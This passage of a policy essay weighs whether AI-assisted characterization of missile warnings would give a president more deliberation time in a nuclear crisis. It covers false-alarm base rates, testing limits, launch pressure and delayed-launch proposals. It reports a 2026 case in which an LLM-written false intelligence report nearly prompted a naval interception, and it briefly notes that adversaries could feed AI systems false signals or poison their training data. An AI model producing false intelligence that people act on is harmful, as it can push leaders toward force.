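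These tools could give a president more time even if the missile analysis got no faster. Calling everyone at once would convene the conference sooner, and a shared summary would shorten the briefing or the discussion before it. AI might be useful for writing the summary, but automatic dialing is old technology, and the open telephone line that the command centers set up in June 1980 needed no software.

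## Whether leaders could rely on a faster assessment

Faster analysis and quicker phone calls help a president only if the people on the call believe the machine's assessment. The argument's fourth premise is that they would believe it and would not use the saved minutes to recheck it.

### A first verdict and a usable one

Suppose NORAD's officers would take three minutes after the first sensor report to judge that the hundred Russian missiles are real, and a new system takes one. If the officers accept the system's assessment at once, the president gains two minutes. But if they need three minutes to check it, they finish four minutes after the first sensor report, and the president loses a minute.

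The machine frees time only if it brings forward the usable verdict, meaning one that leaders are willing to act on:

time saved = time cut from the first verdict − extra time people spend checking it

The extra time depends a lot on what officers can see. In a fictional scenario by Falcone and colleagues, a sergeant used to check each warning against the sensor's settings and raw data. New machine-learning tools then made the raw data inaccessible, so he had less than two minutes and no way to test the tools' verdict. A system that showed the missile's plume and track alongside its verdict might make checking quicker than it is now.

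A machine can also reach a first assessment sooner by requiring less evidence. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, describes the relationship between doing the warning job and producing anomalous reports as "adjustable." For missiles aimed at troops overseas, commanders have chosen speed, under a strategy called "assured" warning. Crews report as quickly as they can and accept more false reports, since troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose little. Warning of an attack on the United States, however, is supposed to be "unambiguous." Leaders therefore learn little from a promise to save two minutes unless they also know the rate of false alarms that comes with it.

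The same instruction shows that checks can be dropped when time is short. In peacetime, operators of the overseas warning system must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may require only one.

The US military recently came close to acting on a first assessment that was wrong. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by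 force. Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

A language model drafting an intelligence report is very different from software tracking a missile, so the case is weak evidence of how accurate the tracking software would be. It is better evidence of how people behave, because they started preparing to use force before anyone had done the check that mattered, even though they probably had much longer than half an hour to do it.

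### Why an accurate machine could still be wrong most of the time

How much checking a machine's report of an attack needs depends on how often such reports are wrong. Because real attacks are so rare, a surprisingly large share of these reports can be false, even if the machine is very accurate.

In 1979 and 1980, the command posts evaluated roughly 100 possible threats to North America each year. If a machine judged that many threats a year and wrongly reported an attack in one of every 1,000 harmless cases, it would produce a false report about once every ten years. At one in 10,000, it would do so about once every hundred years. Because these are averages, the chance of at least one false report in any given decade is about 63 percent at the higher error rate.

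Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that an attack verdict is correct:

P(attack | attack verdict) = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the chance that any one evaluation involves a real attack, *s* is the chance that the machine recognizes a real attack, and *f* is the chance that it reports an attack when there is none.

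Suppose the machine evaluates 10,000 events in a hundred years, only one of which is a real attack, and that it is certain to detect that attack. If it mistakes one in 1,000 harmless events for an attack, it would report about ten false attacks over the century and one real one. Only about 9 percent of its attack reports would be correct, even though it would classify 99.9 percent of harmless events correctly.

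| Rate of false attack verdicts | Average time between them | Chance an attack verdict is right, with one attack per 100 years | The same, with one attack per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 years | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 years | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 years | 91% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 years | 99% | 91% |

Computer security has the same problem, because almost everything that happens on a network is harmless. Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000 that an intrusion detection program needs a very low false alarm rate to be useful. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that people still don't seem to understand how low the rate has to be.

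According to *Man and Machine* (2013), the American radar warning system falsely reported missiles coming from Siberia in October 1960, with a level 5 alarm that was supposed to mean a 99.9 percent likelihood of attack. But the Soviet leader was in New York at the time, which made a Soviet attack very unlikely. His visit lowers *p* in the formula. No radar could have justified 99.9 percent by itself, because the right figure also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

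### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 100 evaluations a year is more than 45 years old, and Hayes notes that no comparable current data are public. The number may well be higher now. According to Hayes, a crew at Buckley typically sees six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift, but hundreds may be fired in a day during recent wars. If there are now 1,000 evaluations a year, a machine with an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce a false attack verdict about once a year.

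The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that one false verdict doesn't make another more likely. Real faults tend to repeat until someone fixes them, as the chip fault did in June 1980. A machine might go thirty years without a false verdict and then produce three in a week. Its long-run error rate could be the same as that of a machine whose errors were independent, but thirty years without an error would be weaker evidence that it was safe.

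Independence matters even more when one system checks another. If an infrared system and a radar each mistake one harmless case in 1,000 for an attack, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong in about one harmless case in a million, which reaches the last row of the table. If both depend on the same software, they may make the same errors, and the combined rate could be close to one in 1,000.

Sensor fusion can weaken this protection. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Richter and Tom (2026) argue that China's attempts to fuse data from several sensors compromise dual phenomenology and make false alarms more likely. An American program that merged infrared and radar data into a single assessment could have the same effect, unless officers could still view each separately.

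The chance of a real attack also changes over time. In a severe crisis, officers might reasonably think that one possible threat in 100 is real. If a machine with an error rate of one in 1,000 then reported an attack, it would be right about 91 percent of the time. But a crisis could also make the machine less reliable, because it might have to sort through more conventional launches and an enemy might be interfering with the sensors. If the error rate rose to one in 100, an attack report would be right only about 50 percent of the time.

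Finally, the formula treats all attack verdicts as equally strong evidence. This understates the strength of the machine's verdict in the imagined launch, which sunlight on clouds is unlikely to explain. Officers would mainly have to rule out a fault or a hack, since the test scenario of November 1979 showed that software can produce convincing signs of a mass attack. They might do that quickly by looking directly at the sensor reports.

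An officer who knew these numbers would be right to pause when the signal is weaker. If officers insist on waiting for radar, an assessment based on infrared data may arrive much sooner, but leaders may still be unable to use it until the radar data arrives.

### Whether testing could settle the matter

In the January 2025 debate at CSIS, Scharre argued that the military has no training data for nuclear war and that AI systems fail in situations their training didn't cover. A system could therefore appear reliable for years in peacetime and then fail in the first real emergency. Scharre also wondered whether a machine's prediction would help leaders who didn't know if they could trust it, or would add "more noise into the mix."

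Scharre compared AI warning systems with self-driving cars. Engineers improved the cars by testing them on the roads where they would be used, and some of those tests led to accidents. They cannot test a warning system in a real nuclear war, and accidents there would be unacceptable. Scharre thought an AI system might give the right answer 80 or 90 percent of the time, which is good enough for many jobs but far too low for this one.

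Mineiro agreed that the command system could tolerate no risk. She replied that pattern recognition and flight-path work are narrower jobs, which the military could vet beforehand, and that people would still judge what the results meant.

The two disagreed less than the debate format suggested. Scharre said machines do well with plenty of data and a clear measure of success. He was happy for them to identify a mobile missile launcher in an image, but thought it would be "a terrible application" to have AI predict a surprise attack. Calculating a missile's path is much more like identifying a launcher, because there is a right answer that engineers can later find out. Deciding whether the country is under attack is harder to test, particularly when the signals are ambiguous.

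Useful data exist for the narrower jobs, because engineers can compare the predicted and actual paths of every missile or space launch that the satellites detect. Recent wars have provided many such launches, but most of those missiles were short-range, and none was part of a mass attack on North America. Falcone and colleagues expect engineers to fill the gaps with simulations, which depend on possibly faulty intelligence about enemy missiles. They warn that software trained too closely on Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one.

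Showing that errors are very rare takes a lot of testing, even with good data. If a machine makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it gives a false attack verdict in fewer than one harmless case out of 10,000, engineers would need 30,000 harmless cases without a mistake. Collecting these would take 300 years at 100 evaluations a year.

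Engineers could test the machine faster by using the 6,500 potential missile events that Space Force personnel track each month, which would provide 30,000 cases in under five months. They could also replay old recordings. But most of the monthly events are probably easy to dismiss, and a machine that handles them perfectly might still do badly on the hundred or so a year that worry experienced officers. Mineiro's reply is therefore convincing for flight paths, which ordinary launches can test, but much less convincing for false reports of an attack.

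### Which objections better AI has weakened

AI has improved enormously since that debate, and some of Scharre's objections are now weaker. To show that AI lacks context, he cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. The system gave the warning its "highest" level of confidence, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought a surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles and knew the new system might not work properly. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

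Scharre said an AI in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was trained to do." That was a reasonable description of many systems in early 2025, but the best models now handle unfamiliar problems far better. Given the same facts, one could easily flag that five missiles make little sense as a first strike. Someone would still have to supply the information that the satellites were new and unproven. His estimate of 80 or 90 percent accuracy is also a poor guide to current systems, though the job still requires an extremely low error rate.

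Better models would still lack data from nuclear war. They might need fewer examples to learn from, but nobody can measure how they would perform in a nuclear war unless one happens. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly warns that AI trained without such data could draw false conclusions that look accurate.

Deliberate deception also remains a problem. Scharre warned that an enemy could feed false signals to an AI system or tamper with its training data so that it appeared to work normally. Mishra and Reiner list resistance to such attacks among the difficult problems that may take longer to solve. Defenders can use better AI to help find tampering, but attackers can use it too.

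The objection about confusion depends more on leaders than on machines, and it is still current. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis. An officer who had used a system every day for years might trust it immediately, but a president would probably be hearing its assessment for the first time in the middle of the emergency. Even a perfectly accurate machine would save no time if the president spent the extra minutes asking whether it could be wrong.

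Good explanations could reduce this doubt. Scharre said that being able to see why a neural network gave a particular answer would be an "absolute gamechanger," but he distinguished this from a model offering a reason that may not be the real one. Officers in a warning center might care less about what happened inside the network than about whether they could check the reason it gave. For example, they could look up whether a track matched a particular launch.

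### Trusting the machine too easily

Leaders use up time if they doubt a machine's assessment, but trusting it without good reason could be worse. Jack Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an article for the Arms Control Association, that using AI throughout the nuclear command system, and in the many systems around it, may create "false confidence" in what leaders are told. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

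Shanahan is especially worried about errors that spread when one system's mistake becomes an input to the next. By the time the mistake reaches a leader, there may be no sign that AI was involved. He writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation. He wants national security leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a rule might help people catch mistakes like the false report about the Chinese ship, which came to light a year after his article.

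His view that language models are too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for this work was partly about the models of 2025. The danger of errors spreading between systems is more lasting, because it comes from how people connect the systems and how little time they have to trace a mistake.

People tend to trust machines too much under stress, and Falcone and colleagues add that a long run of correct "no attack" results could make operators think a system is more accurate than it is. If officers stopped checking the results for this reason, leaders would act on them sooner, and a test that measured only speed would show an improvement. To support the fourth premise, the military would also have to show that the skipped checks were unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists has called for a formal risk assessment of AI in the command system, which might be a good place to require such evidence.

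### Using AI to recognize a false alarm

The fourth premise is that leaders could rely on a machine that reports an attack. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, published in War on the Rocks, Sankaran (2019) argued that a machine might be more useful, and easier to trust, when it reports that there isn't one. He thought that AI might make an already fast warning system only slightly faster. He proposed building an algorithm that could present the case that no attack was happening when everyone feared one.

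Sankaran suggested training the machine on past false alarms and warning failures so that it could quickly test whether a new warning was real. He wanted it to examine the warning from several perspectives rather than just repeat the technical analysis. He thought the existing system protected leaders well from too much information but did little about their fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

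The public record contains only a few serious false alarms, which would provide little training data, but engineers can create more. They can break a sensor on a test network, corrupt a message or feed in an old exercise, and then see whether the software finds the fault. Scharre's objection about missing data is therefore much weaker for software that detects faults than for software that recognizes a nuclear attack, which nobody can stage as a test. A new kind of fault could still fool the software.

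Officers could often check a finding of "false alarm" faster, too. If the software attributes the alarm to an old rocket body or a faulty screen, an officer can check the catalog or the sensors. One good explanation can be enough to dismiss an alarm, whereas confirming an attack means ruling out every plausible innocent explanation. So when the software finds a specific innocent cause, leaders should be able to rely on its verdict sooner after it appears.

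The rarity of attacks also makes reassurance more reliable. Suppose a machine would mistakenly dismiss one real attack in 100, and one in 10,000 of the warnings it evaluates is a real attack. When it reports a false alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is only about one in a million. But a machine that called everything a false alarm would still be right 9,999 times out of 10,000, so officers could learn very little from a long record of correct reassurances about whether the machine would recognize a real attack.

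The two possible errors would also have different consequences. Falcone and colleagues identify two outcomes to avoid, failing to launch when the warning is real and launching irretrievably when it is false. A false report of an attack could lead a president to start a nuclear war, with no way to recall the launch. If the machine wrongly reported that there was no attack, the country would have to absorb the strike, perhaps with its bombers on the ground and its leaders in Washington, but it could probably still retaliate from submarines. Supporters of launch under attack would say this understates the danger of missing a real attack, because an enemy who expected the machine to be fooled might be more willing to strike.

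An enemy might try to fool the assessment software. Falcone and colleagues think that a major nuclear power would be more likely to hide real missiles, to make a first strike more effective. They expect a weaker state or a terrorist group to be more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to provoke a war between others. Software that dismissed warnings too readily would make real missiles easier to hide, and software that confirmed them too readily would make an attack easier to fake.

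The military could reduce the danger of false reassurance by continuing to watch for missiles after the machine classified a warning as false. In the 30-minute budget, the president's order has to go out within 22.5 minutes of the enemy launch. If the machine wrongly dismissed the warning at four minutes and the Greenland radar detected the missiles at eight, more than 14 minutes would remain to correct the mistake, brief the president and decide. With a 15-minute flight, the president has only half a minute to decide after the briefing, so a mistake that delayed the briefing by more than half a minute would make it too late to launch.

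## Whether the saved minutes would go to deliberation

Suppose the machine assesses the hundred Russian missiles two minutes sooner, the officers believe the assessment, and the president is already on the line. The fifth premise is that the president will spend those two minutes deliberating and decide better as a result. But other people on the call could use the time first.

In the 30-minute budget, the briefing ends seven minutes after launch and the president's order must go out by 22.5 minutes. The table shows five things that could happen if the assessment takes one minute instead of three.

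| Where the two minutes go | Briefing ends (minute) | Officers want an answer by (minute) | Time to deliberate (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine, nothing saved | 7 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
| To the president | 5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| To a longer briefing | 7 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
| To waiting for more participants | 7 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
| To a larger safety margin for launch | 5 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| To an earlier request for a decision | 5 | 20.5 | 15.5 |

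Only the first use gives the president longer to deliberate, though some of the others might be worthwhile. Two more minutes of briefing could fit about 300 words. Waiting might bring in a defense secretary who would otherwise miss the call. A larger margin would protect against a slow radio link or missile crew.

Whether a faster assessment gives the president more time to decide depends largely on how the staff set the deadline. If they set it at the last moment an order would still be useful, the president gains time. If they expect an answer within a fixed period after the briefing, say six minutes, the president decides sooner but has no longer to deliberate. The public record doesn't show which they do, but it does contain evidence about the pressure they put on a president.

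### Jamming

Blair uses "jamming" to mean pressure on a president to authorize retaliation quickly during a real or apparent attack. In his account, officers at every level follow checklists as if acting out a script, and everyone expects the president to approve a nuclear response immediately. The officers are also under pressure because they have only minutes to do their own jobs.

General Butler described the same pressure when he complained that the process drove presidents toward launching under attack. In *MAD Fiction*, Blair (2014) took this to mean that a president would need far more will to withhold an attack than to authorize one.

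In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Butler describes a monthly drill called the Missile Threat Conference. He had to stay within three rings of his telephone at all times. The caller would say that NORAD's commander had reported a nuclear attack, explain how NORAD had characterized it, and ask what Butler recommended about "the nature of our reply." In his account in *General Lee Butler Addresses the Canadian Network Against Nuclear Weapons*, the president also says, "I must decide in minutes how to respond."

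In both versions, the caller asks how to reply without first asking whether to reply or how sure NORAD is. If a real conference followed this script and finished the characterization two minutes sooner, the caller would ask about the reply two minutes sooner.

Butler was recalling drills from the early 1990s in speeches against nuclear weapons, and a commander could always have recommended waiting. Blair was also campaigning for change. Still, Butler had run the strategic forces and Blair had served in a launch crew, and they describe the same pressure from opposite ends of the chain of command.

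Civilian advisers might use the saved minutes to press for a launch. Brzezinski told Blair in 2009 that his biggest worry during the night call about an apparent missile attack was how to convince a groggy President Carter that the attack was real and needed an immediate nuclear response. With two extra minutes, Brzezinski might have spent longer persuading Carter, leaving him no more time to think.

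### What happened when satellites added 15 minutes

The United States has gained far more than two minutes of warning before. The radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and the satellites that followed in the early 1970s gave nearly 30. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show some of how the military used the extra time.

In 1960, government planners doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch missiles, which cannot be called back, on warning alone. By 1968, planners at the Strategic Air Command thought firing on warning was the best military answer to a pindown attack but "politically unacceptable." They expected that better warning systems and faster procedures might make it more acceptable. Blair remembered practicing launch on warning a hundred times as a young officer between 1972 and 1974, as the satellites were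 coming into service. Launch under attack entered the war plan as an option in October 1979.

So a good part of the extra warning time went into making a new option possible, and that option had its own deadline. The satellites weren't the only cause; planners also worried that more accurate Soviet missiles would destroy the silos. The satellites also benefited presidents by helping officers dismiss the false alarm of November 1979. But the history casts some doubt on the fifth premise, which assumes that leaders gain time to think when warning comes earlier, because commanders used much of the added time to prepare for a launch.

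### Hearing sooner but knowing less

More recently, presidents have also gained time because STRATCOM calls them earlier. During the Cold War, according to Blair, the United States knew the ranges and testing habits of Soviet missiles and received advance notice of test launches. By 2018, several Asian countries were testing missiles much more often, and it had become harder to tell which launches were dangerous. STRATCOM's commander became the main person to start an emergency conference, sometimes before anyone had confirmed an attack.

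Blair saw this as a way to relieve jamming, but the earlier warnings of possible attacks were less certain, so presidents had to spend some of the extra minutes working out whether they needed to decide anything.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a mathematical model in which an analyst, at each stage of a developing crisis, can alert the leader or wait for more information. Alerting early risks a false alarm, while waiting risks leaving the leader too little time to act. The best time to alert the leader depends on how bad each mistake would be.

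A faster machine could make the choice easier. If it could give officers at minute four the assessment they now reach at minute six, STRATCOM could call the president two minutes earlier without relying on weaker evidence. Alternatively, STRATCOM could keep calling when it does now and give a more certain report. That would give the president no extra time to decide, but a president might well prefer it.

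### What an extra minute is worth

An extra minute is worth most when new evidence arrives during it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the infrared report the president puts the chance of a real attack at 50 percent, and that the Greenland radar detects 99 in 100 such attacks and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 false alarms. By Bayes' rule, if the radar reports missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to 99.9 percent. If the missiles should be in view and the radar reports nothing, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If the extra minute brings no new evidence, the chance stays at 50 percent.

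Brzezinski's night call ended because the other warning systems provided this kind of evidence, and more time to think about the first report would have been a poor substitute for it.

Faster characterization doesn't make the radar report arrive sooner, so the president has the same sensor evidence by the deadline with or without the machine. The two added minutes fall between minute five and minute seven, when the only sensor evidence is probably infrared.

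The president would learn more from a minute saved in sending the order than from one saved in assessing the attack, because the decision could wait until minute 23.5, after another minute of tracking data. Some evidence arrives late. Hart and Goldwater's report for the U.S. Senate lists one radar that would detect land-based missiles only in the last phase of their flight. A Pentagon advisory panel went further in 1970 and said that perhaps no president could be sure of an attack until warheads had exploded, which is too late for launch under attack.

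The early minutes still have some value. Before the radar data arrives, the president could wake up fully, get advisers on the line, and ask what the radar should show if the attack is real. An adviser might also know something the sensors can't detect, for example that the enemy's leader is visiting New York.

A president may need this time more than the officers do. According to *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a review of research, experienced firefighters, pilots and ship commanders under time pressure tend to recognize a familiar pattern and act on it. Novices compare many more alternatives, which takes longer. Butler practiced this decision every month, whereas a president facing a real attack would be close to a novice. But for the same reason, the commander will probably have a recommendation ready before the president has understood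 the question.

Singer (2026) says in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that leaders tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and later dropped them. Those officials had days to reconsider, and leaders can't do much of that in two minutes.

The list of options the president sees could matter as much as the time available. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, ran a survey experiment in which some people could choose only between nuclear strikes, while others also had "don't launch" on the list. More people declined to launch when the list included that option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Weiner concluded that some of those who picked the least deadly strike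 had wanted not to launch but lacked the presence of mind to say so. An extra minute might help such a person think of not launching, but listing that option would also help and would take no extra time.

A longer briefing could even make a strike more likely. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports surveys of 2,957 American adults about an imagined war with Iran. People first chose between continuing a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. They then saw all three options together. The smaller strike gained support, apparently because it looked better beside the larger one. If a STRATCOM commander used two extra minutes to describe more strike options, a president might be swayed in the same way. The respondents were ordinary citizens considering a first strike, with no missiles on the way, so the results are only suggestive.

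Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives some mock presidents two more minutes than others and compares their choices. Such an experiment could use a virtual-reality simulation from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, in which the president has 15 minutes to decide whether to launch the silo-based missiles. The program has recruited students and Washington policy professionals for research on decisions in a nuclear crisis.

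### Reserving the time by rule

Advocates of faster assessment can reply that even if officers take some of the saved time, the president may keep the rest. Mineiro thought that people facing this decision deserve every second. Ford (2010), a former State Department official, also supported the goal of giving leaders more time. He argued in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* that the real issue in disputes over missile alert levels was how much effective decision time leaders would have.

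The reply is mostly right, but a saved minute can do harm if it isn't reserved for deliberation. Suppose officers press the president for a decision two minutes after the briefing, whenever it happens. Without the machine, they press at minute nine, when the Greenland radar should already have detected the missiles. With it, they press at minute seven, when the radar may not have detected anything yet. The president would then have to decide on less evidence because the assessment was faster.

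A rule could prevent this, for example by forbidding anyone on the call to ask the president for a decision before minute 15. The president could still ask questions or give an order before then. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose something similar in spirit. They would print "pause and verify" beside the strike options and build in "friction" to give leaders time to reason.

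With the machine, the briefing ends at minute five, so this rule would protect ten minutes, including the time when the radar first reports. The president would still have 7.5 minutes to answer before the order was due. Without the machine, the rule would protect eight minutes, so most of the benefit comes from the rule, which the government could adopt without AI.

A rule that officers wait until minute 15 before asking the president for a decision would be hard to enforce, because a commander can press a president without formally asking for anything, for example by mentioning the time every thirty seconds. Officers would have to rehearse waiting as often as they now rehearse launching, and they would have less time to recover from anything that went wrong after minute 15.

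An adversary could also cancel the gain with weapons that leave less warning. Singer expects hypersonic gliders to cut decision time to single-digit minutes. Submarine-launched missiles can already make it that short. Weapons that approach from orbit, which *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines, would also leave less warning.

In a 15-minute submarine attack, a rule that barred the request until minute 15 would bar it until the missile landed. The rule would have to count back from minute 7.5, when the last useful order is due. Suppose it bars any request until minute 6.5, one minute before that deadline. Without the machine, the briefing ends at minute 7, so the rule protects no time for deliberation. If the machine shortens the briefing to end at minute 5, the rule protects a minute and a half.

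In this case the president would have time to deliberate only because of the machine, and it is probably the best case for the fifth premise. A coastal radar could have confirmed the launch before the briefing began, so the president would have both kinds of evidence and could use the time to think. But the time budget doesn't include finding the president. If that delayed the briefing by 90 seconds, no protected time would be left.

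The extra time might also change what officers ask. A commander would have little reason to ask a president to launch the silo-based missiles with half a minute left after the briefing, but could ask with two and a half minutes left. Like the satellites, though on a smaller scale, the machine might then create pressure to launch in an attack that the president would otherwise have had to ride out.

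Some submarine attacks would leave no time for deliberation. A 1981 Pentagon report, described by the National Security Archive, considered a case with 3.5 minutes between the first missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system. It found that "no combination of systems and procedure was fast enough" to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order. Detection can take three minutes and the briefing one, so even with an instant assessment, the briefing would end too late.

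## Removing the deadline instead of speeding up the warning

The first premise of the argument for faster characterization is that the deadline is fixed. In the 30-minute budget, the president's order must go out by minute 22.5 for the silo-based missiles to escape the warheads. But the deadline applies only if the president must be able to launch before the warheads land. A country that could safely answer an attack hours later would have no such deadline, and several people who know the nuclear forces well have proposed ways to make that possible.

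### Making it safe to wait

Ford wanted to reduce the incentive to launch missiles quickly and was willing to leave the ability to do so in place. He thought the dispute over alert levels had focused on the wrong thing. Missiles that can be launched within minutes are most dangerous when warning is short and a president expects to lose too much by waiting. A president who was sure of being able to retaliate the next day could let the deadline pass, even with missile crews ready to launch.

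The command system is the main reason a president might doubt that the United States could retaliate after an attack. Blair argued in his early books, which Ford summarizes, that the country had spent heavily on weapons that would survive an attack but neglected the means of sending them orders. He estimated that in the early 1970s the United States could have controlled at most half of the weapons that survived a Soviet attack.

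Ford's main remedy was to build command posts and communication links that would keep working after a large attack. This had looked hopeless during the Cold War. American planners designed Sanguine, a network of buried transmitters, to reach submarines after an attack. They canceled it as the Soviet Union put more warheads on its missiles and the network became less likely to survive. By 2010 both arsenals were much smaller, and a treaty awaiting ratification would limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Ford thought this might make a survivable command system possible, although he didn't propose a design or estimate the cost.

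That hope looks weaker now. China's arsenal has grown, and an enemy with more warheads can aim more of them at command posts. The United States may also expand its forces. Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Congress has paid for reopening missile tubes on submarines and told the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on the silo-based missiles.

Ford's other remedy was missile defense. If a warning showed one or two missiles, a president with a working defense could try to shoot them down and would have little reason to consider a launch in response. This would have been useful in the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. It would help much less in the imagined launch of a hundred missiles, which would probably overwhelm a limited defense. Ford acknowledged this limit and added that a country close to complete protection might be tempted to strike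 first.

Official policy already assumes that the country can wait before retaliating. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the United States "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response" and that its forces can withstand an initial attack. It also expects time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. A president minutes into an attack warning might not find this convincing, though, because Butler and Blair both described procedures that assume the country cannot wait.

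The main objection to waiting is that the president may not survive it. Winnefeld (2019), a former commander of NORAD, warns in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* that if the president dies before acting, it will be very difficult to get a usable order from a successor. A survivable command system would have to protect several possible successors, track which one was in charge, and connect that person to the forces, so buried cables and hardened radios would solve only part of the problem.

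### Giving up the silo-based missiles

In 2018 Blair proposed eliminating the silo-based missiles and launch on warning. The country would rely mainly on submarines, which he wrote could "patiently wait for months" for orders. He wanted the government to make protecting the command system its top priority, even if that meant spending less on new weapons. When a warning came, the staff's first job would be to get the president and the successors to safety rather than to get a decision.

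Eliminating the silo-based missiles wouldn't remove the deadline by itself. If a submarine-launched missile were 15 minutes from Washington, the president would still have only about six minutes to decide, because after it landed there might be nobody able to send an order to American submarines. This is why Blair's proposal depends heavily on fixing the command system.

Losing the silo-based missiles would remove less than a quarter of the American warheads available for prompt use. The United States has up to 400 of these missiles, normally with one warhead each, and the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) puts the total available for prompt use at about 1,800 warheads. An attack would also destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground, but Blair wrote that the two submarines typically on launch-ready patrol in the Pacific could fire about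 200 warheads by themselves.

Supporters of the silo-based missiles care more about what an enemy would think before attacking. Russia would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy the silos. Without the silos, it could badly damage the remaining forces by hitting a few submarine ports, bomber bases and command posts. The silo-based missiles are also a backup in case a fault disables the submarines' missiles or an enemy learns how to find the submarines at sea. Winnefeld wants to keep the silo-based missiles partly as protection against technical failure.

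The silos are valuable as targets and as insurance even if the president doesn't launch their missiles on warning. Harold Brown's separate argument for prompt launch is that the mere possibility of it discourages an attack on the silos. Herman Kahn, a leading Cold War strategist whom Ford quotes, doubted that this threat would always work. An enemy might find a way to fool the warning system, or might not believe that a president would start a nuclear war over a warning that could be false.

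### An order that the president can still cancel

Winnefeld wanted to give the president a third option besides launching immediately and doing nothing. His proposal, "decide under attack," is sometimes credited to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published it but takes no position on such questions.

The president would order a retaliatory strike during the warning, but the forces would wait a few hours before carrying it out. The strike would use submarine missiles, bombers that had taken off in time, and any silo-based missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if the alarm was false, and could change it as more information came in if the attack was real. If the attack killed the president, the forces would carry out the order.

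This would move the first deadline and add a second one. The order would only have to reach the forces before the command posts were destroyed, and would no longer have to leave time for the silo-based missiles to launch and get to a safe distance. If the warheads were due to hit those posts at minute 30 and the order took two minutes to send, the president could wait until minute 28. That is 5.5 minutes later than in the budget, whereas a machine that did a three-minute assessment instantly would save only three minutes. A missile due to hit Washington at minute 15 would still force a decision by minute 13, but the decision would be easier because the president could reverse it.

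Winnefeld worried most about a president who could not tell whether the warning was real. He had watched many exercises and thought such uncertainty very likely. A president forced to choose between launching and doing nothing could fail to answer a real attack or start a war over a false alarm. Under his proposal, a false alarm would become obvious around minute 30, when no warheads landed, and the president would still have hours to cancel.

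The main danger is that the president might order a strike after a false alarm and then be unable to cancel it. Winnefeld considered this risk extremely small, because the country would have to lose its command system in peacetime, or lose the president with no successor available, at the same time as the false alarm. He may have been too optimistic, because a cyberattack, which he noted could cause a false warning, might also cut the links needed to cancel the order. The failures would then be much more likely to happen together than if they had separate causes.

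His proposal also keeps the immediate launch option, so officers could still press a president to use it. For the delayed option to work, they would have to rehearse it and present it just as prominently.

Putting a radio-controlled self-destruct device on each missile, as engineers do for test flights, would also make a launch reversible. According to Ford, Soviet submarine missiles carried such devices during the Cold War in case they went off course. If the president gave the order at minute 22.5 and the last missile left its silo five minutes later, it would land shortly before minute 58, after a half-hour flight. If there were no explosions at minute 30, the alarm would be proven false, leaving more than 25 minutes to destroy the American missiles.

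But Russia would have detected those missiles by then and might already have launched its own. An enemy might also learn how to trigger the devices and make the missiles useless in a real war. Winnefeld's approach avoids both problems by delaying the launch itself.

### Building a delay into the weapons

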